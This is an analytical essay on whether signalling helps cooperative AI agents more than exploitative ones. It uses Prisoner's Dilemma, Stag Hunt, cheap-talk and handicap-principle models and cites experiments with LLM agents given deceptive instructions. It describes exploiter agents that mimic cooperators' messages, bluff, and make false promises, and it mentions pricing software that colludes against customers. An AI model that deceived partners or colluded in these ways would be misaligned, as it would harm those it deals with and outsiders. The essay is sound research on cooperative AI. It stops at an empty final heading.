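# Does the ability to signal help cooperative AI agents more than exploitative ones?

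## The dispute over signalling, and how it can be tested

A signal is an act or message that serves to change a receiver's behaviour by giving it information about the sender. Economists have studied signals in job markets, and biologists have studied them in animals. Signalling now raises questions about AI agents too, which are programs that pursue tasks with some independence and increasingly deal with one another. Signalling may help an agent find trustworthy partners and agree on joint plans with them, but it may also help a dishonest agent pass for a trustworthy one. Researchers have given reasons to expect either effect to be larger.

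Two purchasing agents, each working for a small firm, can either wait and place a joint order or buy alone. If both wait, both get a very good price. If one waits and the other buys alone, the one that waited gets nothing. Each would wait if it expected the other to wait, but neither can tell what the other will do, so both may buy alone and bid up the price. A message might change this. If one agent announces that it will wait and the other believes it, waiting becomes the better choice for both. But an agent loses nothing by announcing this, and it can still buy alone afterwards.

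Messages of this kind are cheap talk: sending them carries no penalty, they bind nobody, and the receiver cannot verify them. A costly signal penalizes the sender, either whenever it is sent or only when it is false. The standard example is a good grade in a hard course, from which an employer can learn something because a weak student would find it too hard to earn. An honest signal is one that on average matches the sender's true type or intended action, for whatever reason, so a signal can be honest even if its sender does not have good character.

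Here, a cooperator is an agent that takes the jointly beneficial action when it expects its partner to do the same. An exploiter gains by getting others to cooperate and then not cooperating itself. It may do this as a mimic, copying the signal of another type, for instance by opening with the phrases that cooperators use. A bluff overstates the sender's strength, resolve or intention, as when a driver heading towards another car swears not to swerve.

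### Three games

How much a message can do depends on what the agents stand to gain, as two small games show. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) builds both games from the same four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, and changes only their order. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating means hunting a stag, which takes two hunters, and defecting means settling for a hare.

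| What happens | Your payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Your payoff in the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| You defect, your partner cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| You cooperate, your partner defects | 0 | 0 |

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the extra payoff from defecting against a partner who cooperates, and fear is the loss avoided by defecting against a partner who defects. Fear equals 1 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Greed is 5 − 3 = 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma but 3 − 5 = −2 in the Stag Hunt, so a hunter who trusts its partner to cooperate has no reason to defect.

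That is why talk has an obvious use in the Stag Hunt. Let *p* be the probability you give to your partner's hunting stag. Hunting stag then earns you 5*p* on average, and hunting hare earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Stag is better once *p* exceeds one third, so a message only has to raise your confidence above that level. Other payoffs can require more confidence. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that pays 1 for a joint stag, 0 for any hare and −1.2 for a lone stag, which requires about 55% confidence. The paper describes the announcement "Stag" as self-committing, because if your partner believes it and hunts stag, your best reply is to hunt stag too. But in the first game, a hunter set on hare earns 3 instead of 1 when its partner hunts stag, so it also has a reason to announce "Stag".

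In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the value of *p*. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A cooperator that acts on a promise therefore earns less than it would by defecting, and exploiters send messages to take advantage of its willingness to do so. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that better communication alone cannot solve this game, because each player wants to defect whatever the other says or intends. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the partner does would solve it. Repetition can also help, since players have a reason to keep their word when a partner can retaliate in later rounds.

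The third game is a public goods game with more than two players. Each player can contribute to something that all of them enjoy, and nobody can exclude those who contribute nothing. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) uses a version in which four agents share an apple orchard. Each round, every agent either harvests or cleans. The harvesters split the apples equally and the cleaners get none. Eight units of waste arrive per round and each cleaner removes four, so at least two agents have to clean to stop the waste from growing. Once the waste passes 15 units the crop starts to shrink, and at 100 there are no apples left. An agent that promises to clean and then harvests keeps its share of the crop, and the others cannot punish it by refusing to clean without also damaging the orchard for themselves. In the two-player games,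 a deceived agent can stop cooperating with the partner that deceived it without harming anyone else.

### The arguments on both sides

Dafoe and colleagues make the main argument for each side in the same paper. They propose a research programme for building AI systems that cooperate well, and end by asking what harm the programme might do. One of their worries is coercion, by which they mean getting something from another agent through threats or force. They count deception among the abilities that help with it. They argue that to communicate cooperatively with a partner whose interests partly conflict with its own, an agent has to learn to send messages that others take as honest, and to tell honesty from deception in the messages it receives. But "coercive communication benefits from the same abilities," so an agent trained to reassure its partners can use the same skill on agents it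 means to exploit.

A page later they ask whether some abilities might nonetheless favour cooperation. They suggest skill at cheap talk, which they call "plausibly cooperation-biased" because an agent can ignore a channel that does not benefit it. A capability has an asymmetric benefit when it helps cooperators more than it helps exploiters. The argument takes up one sentence of their paper and relies on a single experiment.

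That experiment, reported in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), trained agents by trial and error in two apple-gathering games, one of them closely related to the orchard game above. Each agent could broadcast a symbol at every step, and the part of it that chose symbols earned a reward whenever a symbol changed what another agent did. The part that chose actions learned only from apples. A listener that lost apples by heeding a speaker would thus learn to ignore that speaker, so a speaker would have to offer something useful to gain influence. Consistent with this account, the agents that messages influenced most also tended to earn the most reward across 100 training conditions, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

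This is weaker support than it seems, because a correlation between being influenced and earning well might have other causes, and the experiment included no agents built to exploit their listeners. Jaques and colleagues also say that the result may not carry over to one-shot encounters. Their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would lose its influence. An agent that meets a stranger only once cannot learn in time that the stranger's messages are worthless.

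The argument has another gap, because the freedom to ignore messages limits a listener's losses, at least where it can find out whether listening helps, but not a liar's gains. If most messages are honest, listening helps on average, so a sensible agent will keep listening even while a minority of senders cheat it.

Dafoe and colleagues respond to worries about dual use more generally. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody makes them, just as the balance between chess players hardly changes if they all train, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. If this holds for signalling, better lie detectors would offset better liars, and honest agents would keep the benefit of clearer communication. The argument is plausible where skill spreads widely and evenly, a condition that Dafoe and colleagues set themselves. But it gives little reason to think that a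 weak agent would be protected against a strong one, and detection may not improve as fast as deception.

They also list advances that may be especially useful for honest communication. Trusted mediators can pass on information or hold the parties to an arrangement. Reputation systems record how an agent has behaved, so an agent that lies loses business later. Trusted hardware can verify an observation, so the receiver doesn't have to rely on the sender's report. Norms against lying attach social penalties to deceit. In each case something other than the sender's word supports the message, which makes these advances better candidates than skill with words for helping cooperative agents more than exploitative ones. The paper does not test any of them.

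Favouring some capabilities over others is a case of differential technology development, the older, more general idea that how fast some technologies arrive relative to others can greatly affect how well things turn out. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, wants to support "differential progress" on cooperation, meaning faster progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of settings than on those that also serve deception, manipulation or the disempowerment of others. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin made the case for this in a March 2022 seminar, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2022). They argued that skills which help an agent perform well among other agents can lower social welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation, and that the Foundation should steer away from "dangerously dual-use" ones. They added that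 nobody can know whether progress is differential without a rigorous way to define and measure it, and they presented early work towards one. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) later combined Clifton and Martin's aim with the 2020 paper's examples of mediators, reputation and verifying hardware.

*Back-fire Risks*, a unit in the Foundation's curriculum, gives less reason to hope that capabilities can be sorted into good and bad ones. It says that essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others' learning, behaviour or understanding of the world is dual-use, which plainly includes signalling. The unit illustrates differential development with fast cars and seat belts, where the order of invention affects how many people die on the roads, but says there is no clear answer yet to what the seat belts of cooperative AI would be. The Foundation's funding call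 *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* asks researchers to investigate how far differential development is possible at all. So even the people most sympathetic to the 2020 suggestion about cheap talk do not treat it as settled.

### A test with the channel open and closed

Both sides make claims about payoffs, which an experimenter can check by running the same game with and without a message channel. The experimenter measures the cooperators' payoff and the payoff gap, which is an exploiter's average payoff minus that of the cooperators it plays with. Signalling has favoured the cooperators if opening the channel raises their payoff without widening the gap, and it has favoured the exploiters if it lowers the cooperators' payoff and widens the gap.

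Tests should measure both cooperators' payoffs and the gap between their payoffs and exploiters', because signalling can raise the first while widening the second. Suppose that agents meet in random pairs for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that a share *q* of them are exploiters. Without a signalling channel, cooperators have no grounds to expect cooperation, so everyone defects and earns 1. If the channel is open, every agent promises to cooperate, and the cooperators believe it, then a cooperator earns 3 from another cooperator and 0 from an exploiter. Cooperators therefore average 3(1 − *q*), which is more than 1 as long as *q* is below two thirds. With one exploiter in ten, cooperators average 2.7 and exploiters average 4.6. When a cooperator meets an exploiter, the gap between their payoffs is 5, up from 0 without the channel.

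In this example cooperators are right to keep listening, since ignoring all messages would return their payoff to 1. But exploiters have gained more from the channel than cooperators have. If successful types also spread, through imitation or because developers copy whatever earns well, exploiters will multiply until cooperators are worse off than they were without the channel. Researchers who reported only the cooperators' payoff would miss this.

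Cooperation rates and group totals can also mislead. Suppose an exploiter and a cooperator would both have defected, but the exploiter persuades the cooperator to cooperate and then defects anyway. The cooperation rate rises and the pair's total payoff goes from 2 to 5, but the cooperator's own payoff falls from 1 to 0.

The experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues shows how the test could be run. They gave language-model agents neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions, then ran both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the orchard game with the channel open and with it silent, so that each type's payoffs can be compared across the two conditions. Lorè and colleagues also compare play with and without messages, but they study whether agents stick to their actions and did not deliberately include exploitative ones. With language models, opening a channel adds text to the prompt as well as information,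 and the text alone may change what a model does. To help separate the two effects, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions with unrelated filler in place of the partner's message.

The comparison has another limit, which is harder to remove through better design. It shows what happens when agents of a given skill gain a signalling channel, but the dispute is partly about what happens when agents become more skilled. That effect may depend on which skill improves, because "signalling ability" covers at least three skills.

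Sending is the skill of composing messages that others believe and act on. It can help a cooperator convey good intentions or an exploiter hide bad ones, and in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma the exploiter may have more to gain from it. Reading is the skill of predicting how a sender will act from its message and past behaviour. It protects cooperators, but exploiters can also use it to find gullible partners. Proving is the skill of backing a claim with more than one's word, such as a record the receiver can check or a sacrifice a liar would not make. An exploiter that plans to defect has trouble proving that it will cooperate, though it may still prove something irrelevant, or offer no proof if nobody requires it.

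The claims of 2020 conflict less than they seem to once sending, reading and proving are treated separately. The warning that coercion draws on the same abilities applies most strongly to sending. The argument that agents can ignore a bad channel depends on their reading well enough to know when it is bad. The tools on the paper's list mostly concern proving. An experiment that gives every agent a more fluent model improves both sending and reading, so it cannot show which of the two caused the result.

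## What theory says about messages that cost nothing

Agents can't prove anything through cheap talk, so its effect depends on how well they send and interpret messages and on what each side knows about the other's interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of how those interests limit what cheap talk can convey.

Suppose a builder's agent knows what a job will cost, and a client's agent has to set the budget. The cost *t* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The client wants the budget *a* to match the cost and loses (*a* − *t*)² if it does not. The builder wants a slightly higher budget, *t* + *b*, and loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Both agents know *b*, the bias of the sender (the builder's agent).

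Let *b* be 0.05. If the client believed exact figures, a builder with a cost of 0.40 would report 0.45. A client that expected this would subtract 0.05, so the builder would add 0.10 instead, and so on without end. Exact reports therefore cannot stay honest, but Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* why vaguer ones can. If the client recognises only a few coarse messages, such as "small", "medium" and "large", even the smallest possible exaggeration may be too big to be worth making.

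Each range that these words cover must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, *b*. A client that hears a range sets the budget at its midpoint. A builder whose cost lies on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise builders just to one side of the boundary would switch. If the ranges below and above a boundary *t* have lengths *L* and *M*, the two budgets are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *M*/2, and the point halfway between them is *t* + (*M* − *L*)/4. The builder wants a budget of *t* + *b*, so it is indifferent when the halfway point equals *t* + *b*, which gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*.

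With a bias of 1/20, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1, with cuts at about 0.133 and 0.467, and the client responds with budgets of about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. Four ranges do not fit, because the added lengths alone would total 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. No builder gains by lying. For example, a builder with a cost of 0.10 would like a budget of 0.15. Honestly saying "small" gets it 0.067, which is 0.083 too low, while saying "medium" would get it 0.3, which is 0.15 too high.

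As interests diverge, the increments grow and fewer ranges fit. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, a bias of 0.1 only two, and a bias of 0.25 or more leaves a single range, which means that the message carries no information at all. (Part of the original proof was faulty, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum to *Strategic Information Transmission*, repaired it and confirmed the theorem.)

The builder gains nothing on average from its bias, because the client allows for it and the average budget equals the average cost. Both sides lose from the vagueness. With three ranges, the client's expected loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 with no information, and the builder's loss is always 0.0025 higher than the client's. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides do best with the largest possible number of ranges, judged before the sender learns its information.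 The builder would do better still if it could commit to reporting exact costs.

A reader that knows a sender's bias and reasons correctly cannot be fooled on average. That is reassuring for cooperators, but an agent that meets a stranger may not know what the stranger wants.

### Babbling

Farrell and Rabin illustrate uncertainty about the sender with a company that is hiring Sally. The company wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth. High-ability and low-ability types then send different messages, which economists call separating. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability even when hers is low. Both types then pool on the same message, and the company learns nothing from it. A message is self-signalling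 if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, so "My ability is high" is self-signalling in the first case but not in the second.

Cooperators and exploiters usually both want their partner to cooperate, so both have reason to send whatever message would encourage it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models distrust between groups, where a "bad" type never cooperates but every type gains when the receiver does. It proves that with costless messages, the only stationary equilibrium outcome is babbling, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them.

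Babbling is also possible where nobody has a reason to lie. If the company ignores everything Sally says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, the company is right to ignore her. The same reasoning applies to any cheap talk between a sender and a receiver, so a babbling equilibrium always exists. The usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria do not remove it. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that these methods restrict what a receiver may conclude from a message that no sender was expected to use. A babbling sender can use every possible message at random, so no message is unexpected.

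Farrell and Rabin nonetheless call babbling absurd when the parties share a language and have no motive to deceive. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A listener who shares the speaker's language may disbelieve a message but will still understand it. Agents without a common language lack this starting point. Jaques and colleagues note that self-interested agents in earlier work failed to learn to use channels whose symbols had no prior meaning, so they gave their own agents a reward for influencing others.

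In a babbling outcome, everyone gets what they could have got with the channel closed, so signaling helps exploiters no more than cooperators. But honest agents miss out on the cooperation they could have arranged if others had believed them.

### Can a promise to hunt stag be believed?

Agents also talk about what they plan to do, and such a message can change the speaker's own incentives. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues who want to eat together at one of three equally good restaurants. When Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the message is self-committing, because she has a reason to go there if she thinks Roberto believes her. It is also self-signalling, because if she were going elsewhere she would not want him to go to Eatery 2. A message with both properties is credible, so Susan's message is enough for the two to meet.

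"I will hunt stag" is self-committing too, but Robert Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, objected that this is not enough to make it credible. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a hunter that plans to hunt hare earns 3 instead of 1 if its partner hunts stag. It will therefore make the same announcement as a sincere stag hunter, so its partner cannot use the announcement to tell which it will hunt.

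A hunter may falsely announce "Stag" even when a joint stag hunt is worth 5 to it. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) describes a speaker that expects its partner to ignore the message but sees some chance that the partner will believe it and hunt stag. Hunting hare earns the speaker 1, plus 2 more if the partner hunts stag. If the chance of being believed is 20%, hunting stag earns 5 × 0.2 = 1 on average and hunting hare earns 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. The speaker therefore hunts hare but still announces "Stag", which raises its expected payoff from 1 to 1.4 and gives the partner good reason to distrust the message.

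The objection depends on the hare hunter benefiting when its partner hunts stag. If hare instead brings 3 whatever anyone else does, a hare hunter gains nothing by luring its partner after the stag. It has no reason to be honest either, but even a slight dislike of lying would make its announcement truthful.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection on students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. The risky choice paid 90 if both players made it. The safe choice paid 70 if both made it and 80 if the partner took the risk, so a player who intended to play safe gained 10 by misleading their partner into taking the risk. Without messages, both players made the risky choice in 16% of pairs. This rose to 86% when one player could first send a written note saying which choice they intended to make. Aumann's conclusion that an agreement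 of this kind "conveys no information about what the players will do" was clearly wrong for these players.

Yet there was some evidence that senders responded to the incentive to mislead. Senders made the safe choice only 30 times out of 330, but in 19 of those 30 cases they had announced the risky one. Charness also ran a game from earlier work by Cooper and colleagues, in which the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner chose. In that game, only 3 of 23 safe choices followed a misleading announcement. The numbers are small, but they differ in the direction we would expect from Aumann's argument.

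Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players announce their plans in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* and found more support for Aumann. Charness reports that after both players had announced the risky choice, they made it only 50% of the time when a player choosing the safe option had a stake in the partner's choice, compared with 96% when that player had none. But when Charness used their payoffs and let only one player send a message, 84% of pairs reached the good outcome. The results may differ because messages were harder to interpret when both players sent them at once, or because the groups of subjects differed.

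Joseph Farrell suggested in 1988 that the order of events matters. If the speaker chooses its action before writing its message, the message cannot influence that choice, and Aumann's criticism is compelling. If the speaker talks first, it can still choose based on how it expects its partner to react. When Charness had speakers choose their action before writing their message, the good outcome fell from 86% to 38%. Groups varied widely. After the sender announced the risky choice, senders and receivers in one group always made that choice, while those in another made it only 7% of the time. Schlag and Vida, in *Believing When Credible*, later built a theory in which receivers believe a message whenever they can make sense of doing so, and credibility in that theory also depends on timing. Timing matters for software too, since a program may choose an action before it composes its message,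 and its partner often cannot tell.

Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, reply differently by dropping the assumption that players reason without limit. They model inexperienced players who think only a few steps ahead about each other. In their model, talk helps in common-interest games where each player benefits from the other's higher effort. Aumann expected talk to fail in this kind of game. Agranov, in *Communication in Stag Hunt Games*, finds in experiments that talk improves efficiency when both players gain from the better outcome and does little otherwise.

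These replies mostly concern players who know each other's payoffs and would all cooperate if they trusted each other. An exploiter's partner does not have that assurance. Baliga and Morris show how much this matters with an example of two firms that must each decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90 and returns 100, but only if both firms invest. There is a one in five chance that one firm secretly has a cost of 110, in which case it will never invest. The other firm stands to gain 10 or lose 90, so it must be more than 90% confident that the first will invest. It can be at most 80% confident, so without talk neither firm invests.

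If each firm also loses 1 whenever the other invests, a high-cost firm, which never invests itself, prefers its partner to stay out and admits that its cost is high. A claim of low cost is therefore believable, and two low-cost firms both invest. If each firm instead gains 1 whenever the other invests, the high-cost firm wants its partner to invest and also claims a low cost, so the claim carries no information. No equilibrium then has any investment, even though joint investment would be worth 11 to each firm instead of 9.

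How much harm mimics do depends on how much confidence cooperation requires. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, hunting stag is worthwhile if the partner is at least one-third likely to do the same. If one hunter in five were set on hare and every hunter announced "Stag", nobody could tell from the announcements who was who, but the odds would still justify the other hunters in hunting stag. Messages that don't distinguish cooperators from mimics can still help cooperators settle on a plan, provided that there are enough cooperators to make the risk worthwhile.

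### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

A promise to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. Defecting always gives the speaker a higher payoff, so it has no reason to keep the promise, and a speaker that plans to defect still wants its partner to believe the promise. Longer conversations do not change this, because they do not change the payoffs.

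Charness also ran this game with the same written notes. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time but cooperated in only about 10% of those cases, and receivers cooperated in about 9%. So the subjects who had trusted each other's notes in the Stag Hunt did not trust written messages indiscriminately.

Human players often cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes. Farrell and Rabin suggest that these players would rather cooperate with a cooperator than take advantage of one, which in effect turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Talk can then help them coordinate, but it cannot help them identify an exploiter, because an exploiter makes the same promise.

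Repetition can change the result of the first of the two tests. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *d* of another, and one player proposes that both cooperate until somebody defects, after which both defect for good. Keeping to this plan earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping to the plan is at least as good when *d* is one half or more, so the proposal is then self-committing.

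The proposal is still not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two rival producers, one of which says "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The speaker would want its rival to cut output even if it did not intend to cut its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an exploiter that proposes cooperation and defects immediately earns 5 instead of 1 in the first round, and afterwards is no worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated. The proposal would be self-signalling only if the punishment took more than those 4 points from the exploiter.

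Repetition limits how much a liar can take from each victim. The victim loses 1 point in the first round, then stops cooperating. The victim can also compare its partner's messages with its partner's past behaviour, and Lorè and colleagues list such histories among the ways talk can become credible. An exploiter that can find new partners, or return under a new name, escapes both limits and collects its 4 points again each time.

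### Ignoring a bad channel

The 2020 suggestion that skill at cheap talk favours cooperation depends on listeners being free to ignore what they hear. A larger Stag Hunt shows how much that freedom protects them.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a stag hunt game with four language-model agents, each of which broadcasts a single word before choosing stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each gets 10. If any agent chooses hare, those that chose stag get 0. An agent that chooses hare always gets 3.

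If a receiver has one partner, who has said "stag" and is sincere with probability *s*, hunting stag earns 10*s* on average, so the receiver should trust the message only if *s* exceeds 0.3. With three partners who have all said "stag", all three must be sincere. If they decide independently, the probability of that is *s*³, so *s* must exceed the cube root of 0.3, or about 0.67. Messages reliable enough to act on in a pair can therefore be far too unreliable in a group.

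The table compares a receiver that always trusts with a well-calibrated one, whose estimate of *s* matches the true frequency. The entries are average payoffs after every partner has said "stag".

| Chance that each partner is sincere | One partner, always trusts | One partner, calibrated | Three partners, always trusts | Three partners, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
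| 0.7 | 7 | 7 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 3 |

The calibrated receiver never averages less than 3, because it can always go after hare. It sometimes gets nothing, but only when the odds justified the risk. The receiver that always trusts averages less than 3 as soon as sincerity drops below the threshold. So the argument is correct within its assumptions. If the other agents' behaviour is fixed and the receiver judges it accurately, access to messages cannot lower its average payoff.

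That guarantee is modest, because it would hold even if liars took almost all of the channel's value. With one partner, the advantage of listening over always hunting hare shrinks from 6 points to nothing as sincerity falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and the guarantee holds throughout.

It also requires good judgement of sincerity, which a skilled liar tries to undermine. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) uses the term credulity for placing too much trust in messages despite knowing the sender's incentives. Suppose a receiver in the four-player hunt puts each partner's sincerity at 0.8 when it is really 0.5. It expects 5.12 from the stag but gets 1.25 on average, less than half of what it would have earned by ignoring everyone. Excessive suspicion can lose it even more. A receiver that puts sincerity at 0.6 when it is really 0.9 settles for 3 when the stag would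 have earned it 7.29 on average. Human receivers make both errors, according to the research that Lorè and colleagues review. Trial and error can correct them, as it could for the agents that Jaques and colleagues trained, but only if the receiver survives enough encounters with senders whose habits do not change.

Another problem arises when senders adjust their actions to whether anyone is listening. Imagine two drivers heading towards each other on a narrow road. If both swerve, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, both get 0. When the drivers can't communicate and nothing distinguishes them, in equilibrium each swerves with probability one third and gets about 1.67 on average. Now suppose the first driver has a radio that can only transmit and the second has one that can only receive. The first announces that it will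 hold its course. The second believes this and swerves, so the first gets 5 and the second gets 1.

Nobody has lied, and the listener has made no mistake, because ignoring the message once the speaker is committed to its course would bring the listener 0. But a driver that visibly had no radio would have kept its average of 1.67. Being free to ignore a message protects an agent here only if the speaker knows beforehand that the agent will ignore it. The channel has raised the pair's total from about 3.33 to 6 by preventing collisions, but it has left the listener worse off than before and 4 points behind a driver it had been equal to. Ellingsen and Östling likewise find games in which one-way communication lowers average payoffs, and others in which two-way communication does harm. Farrell and Rabin report that if both players can talk for long enough, each can expect at least what it would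 get in the other's favourite equilibrium. For these drivers that minimum is 1, which is still below 1.67.

Finally, the argument covers only the agent that ignores messages. In the four-player hunt, a receiver that distrusts its partners and goes after hare secures its own 3 points, but if the other three were sincere and went for the stag, each of them ends up 10 points worse off than if the receiver had joined them. A hunter therefore has to judge both whether its partners mean what they say and whether they will believe one another.

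People outside the conversation may be unable to protect themselves by ignoring messages, since they receive none. If the two producers who talk about cutting output succeed, they share higher profits and their customers pay higher prices. Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law treats such talk as dangerous even though theory gives each firm reason to doubt the other, and that experiments generally support the law. Dafoe and colleagues raise the same concern about bidders who collude in an auction, and cite work arguing that pricing software may increase the risk of collusion even without explicit communication. Under a test that compares payoffs with the channel open and closed, two colluding agents would count as cooperators helped by signalling, since both earn more and neither exploits the other. An experimenter would have to measure outsiders' payoffs as well to detect the harm.

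## What keeps signals honest: the handicap principle and its revision

Cheap talk cannot distinguish cooperators from exploiters when both want the same response, because both can send the same message. A signal can distinguish them if it is harder for exploiters to send. The economist Michael Spence worked out this idea for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's education but not their ability. Suppose education adds nothing to productivity, but able people complete it with less time, effort and money. If employers pay educated applicants more, education may be worthwhile only for able people, and employers will then be right to treat it as evidence of ability. As Penn and Számadó recount in *The Handicap Principle* (2019), Spence thought this difference in costs was critical, because education cannot distinguish applicants "unless the costs of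 signalling are negatively correlated with productive capability".

Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi used a related idea to explain the peacock's tail. A sickly male would gain by looking healthy, so a peahen needs a reason to trust the display. Zahavi argued in *Mate Selection* (1975) that the tail is a handicap that makes survival harder, so a male that survives with one has passed a test. He later extended this argument, which became known as the handicap principle, to all communication and put more weight on waste, claiming that an animal proves it has resources to spare by squandering some. Thorstein Veblen had said much the same about rich people and luxury goods in *The Theory of the Leisure Class*.

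Biologists were sceptical of the handicap principle at first. Richard Dawkins objected that if females preferred handicaps for their own sake, selection should produce males with one leg and one eye. Early mathematical models also contradicted Zahavi, because a female that chose a handicapped male passed the handicap on to her offspring.

Alan Grafen changed most biologists' minds about the handicap principle with *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). In his main example, a male of quality *q*, a number between 0 and 1, survives with probability *q* to the power *a*, where *a* is how much he advertises. Each extra unit of advertising multiplies his chance of survival by *q*, so a male of quality 0.7 loses 30% of that chance and a male of quality 0.5 loses half. Suppose the extra unit raises mating success by 60%. Fitness is survival times mating success, so it changes by a factor of 0.7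 × 1.6 = 1.12 for the better male and 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 for the worse one. Only the better male gains by advertising more, so females can judge quality from the display.

Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that honesty between parties with conflicting interests requires waste. John Maynard Smith, the best-known critic of the handicap principle, publicly apologised to Zahavi, and the principle entered the textbooks.

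### When a signal separates the types

A signal separates two types if the benefit of being believed covers the honest sender's cost but not the mimic's. Suppose this benefit is 2 for both types. The table shows what each type would gain by sending the signal if receivers always believed it.

| Honest sender's cost | Mimic's cost | Honest sender's gain | Mimic's gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
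| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Only honest senders signal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Both types signal |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 | Only honest senders signal, at no cost |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Some mimics signal, and receivers are wary |

When both types lose 0.5 by signaling, both send the signal and receivers learn nothing from it. If receivers respond anyway, because honest senders are common enough, both types lose 0.5 on an uninformative signal. If receivers stop responding, senders have no reason to signal and stop too.

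*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulates populations in which each signal costs the same whoever sends it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this equal cost did not keep exploiters out. Signals that drew cooperation spread until exploiters took advantage of them, and defection remained more common than cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, almost everyone came to cooperate, mostly using low-cost signals. In both games, how common a signal became depended more on its net return, including the cooperation it drew, than on its cost.

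The last row of the table is an intermediate case. If receivers always responded to the signal, every mimic would send it, and if they never responded, nobody would. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, describe the result as a hybrid equilibrium, in which some mimics signal and receivers respond only some of the time. Suppose that half of all senders are honest and that a receiver needs 80% confidence to respond. If a quarter of the mimics signal, exactly 80% of signals are honest. If receivers then respond to half of the signals, a mimic gains an average of 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 by signalling, so it has no reason to signal more or less often. An honest sender still gains 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, a third of the 1.5 it would gain if nobody cheated.

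A signal can be honest even if every sender gives up the same amount to send it, as long as honest senders gain more from being believed. Take the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an 80% chance of another round after each one. A cooperator that stays with a trusting partner earns 3 a round instead of 1 for an expected five rounds, so the partner's trust is worth 10 to it. An exploiter that defects once and leaves earns 5 instead of 1, so trust is worth only 4 to it. If each must pay a fee of 4.5 before it starts with a new partner, the cooperator still gains 5.5 and the exploiter loses 0.5. Moving from victim to victim doesn't help the exploiter, because it must pay the fee each time. Charles Godfray's 1991 model of begging chicks works in a similar way. A given cry reduces every chick's fitness by the same amount, but food benefits a hungry chick more.

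However, a signal separates only types that differ in what they lose or gain by sending it, and cooperators and exploiters may not differ in this way. A peacock's tail may distinguish healthy males from sickly ones. An expensive office may distinguish rich firms from poor ones, but a rich swindler can rent one too. The entry fee of 4.5 distinguishes agents that expect to stay from agents that expect to leave, which helps only if the exploiters are the ones that leave.

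### Honesty without waste

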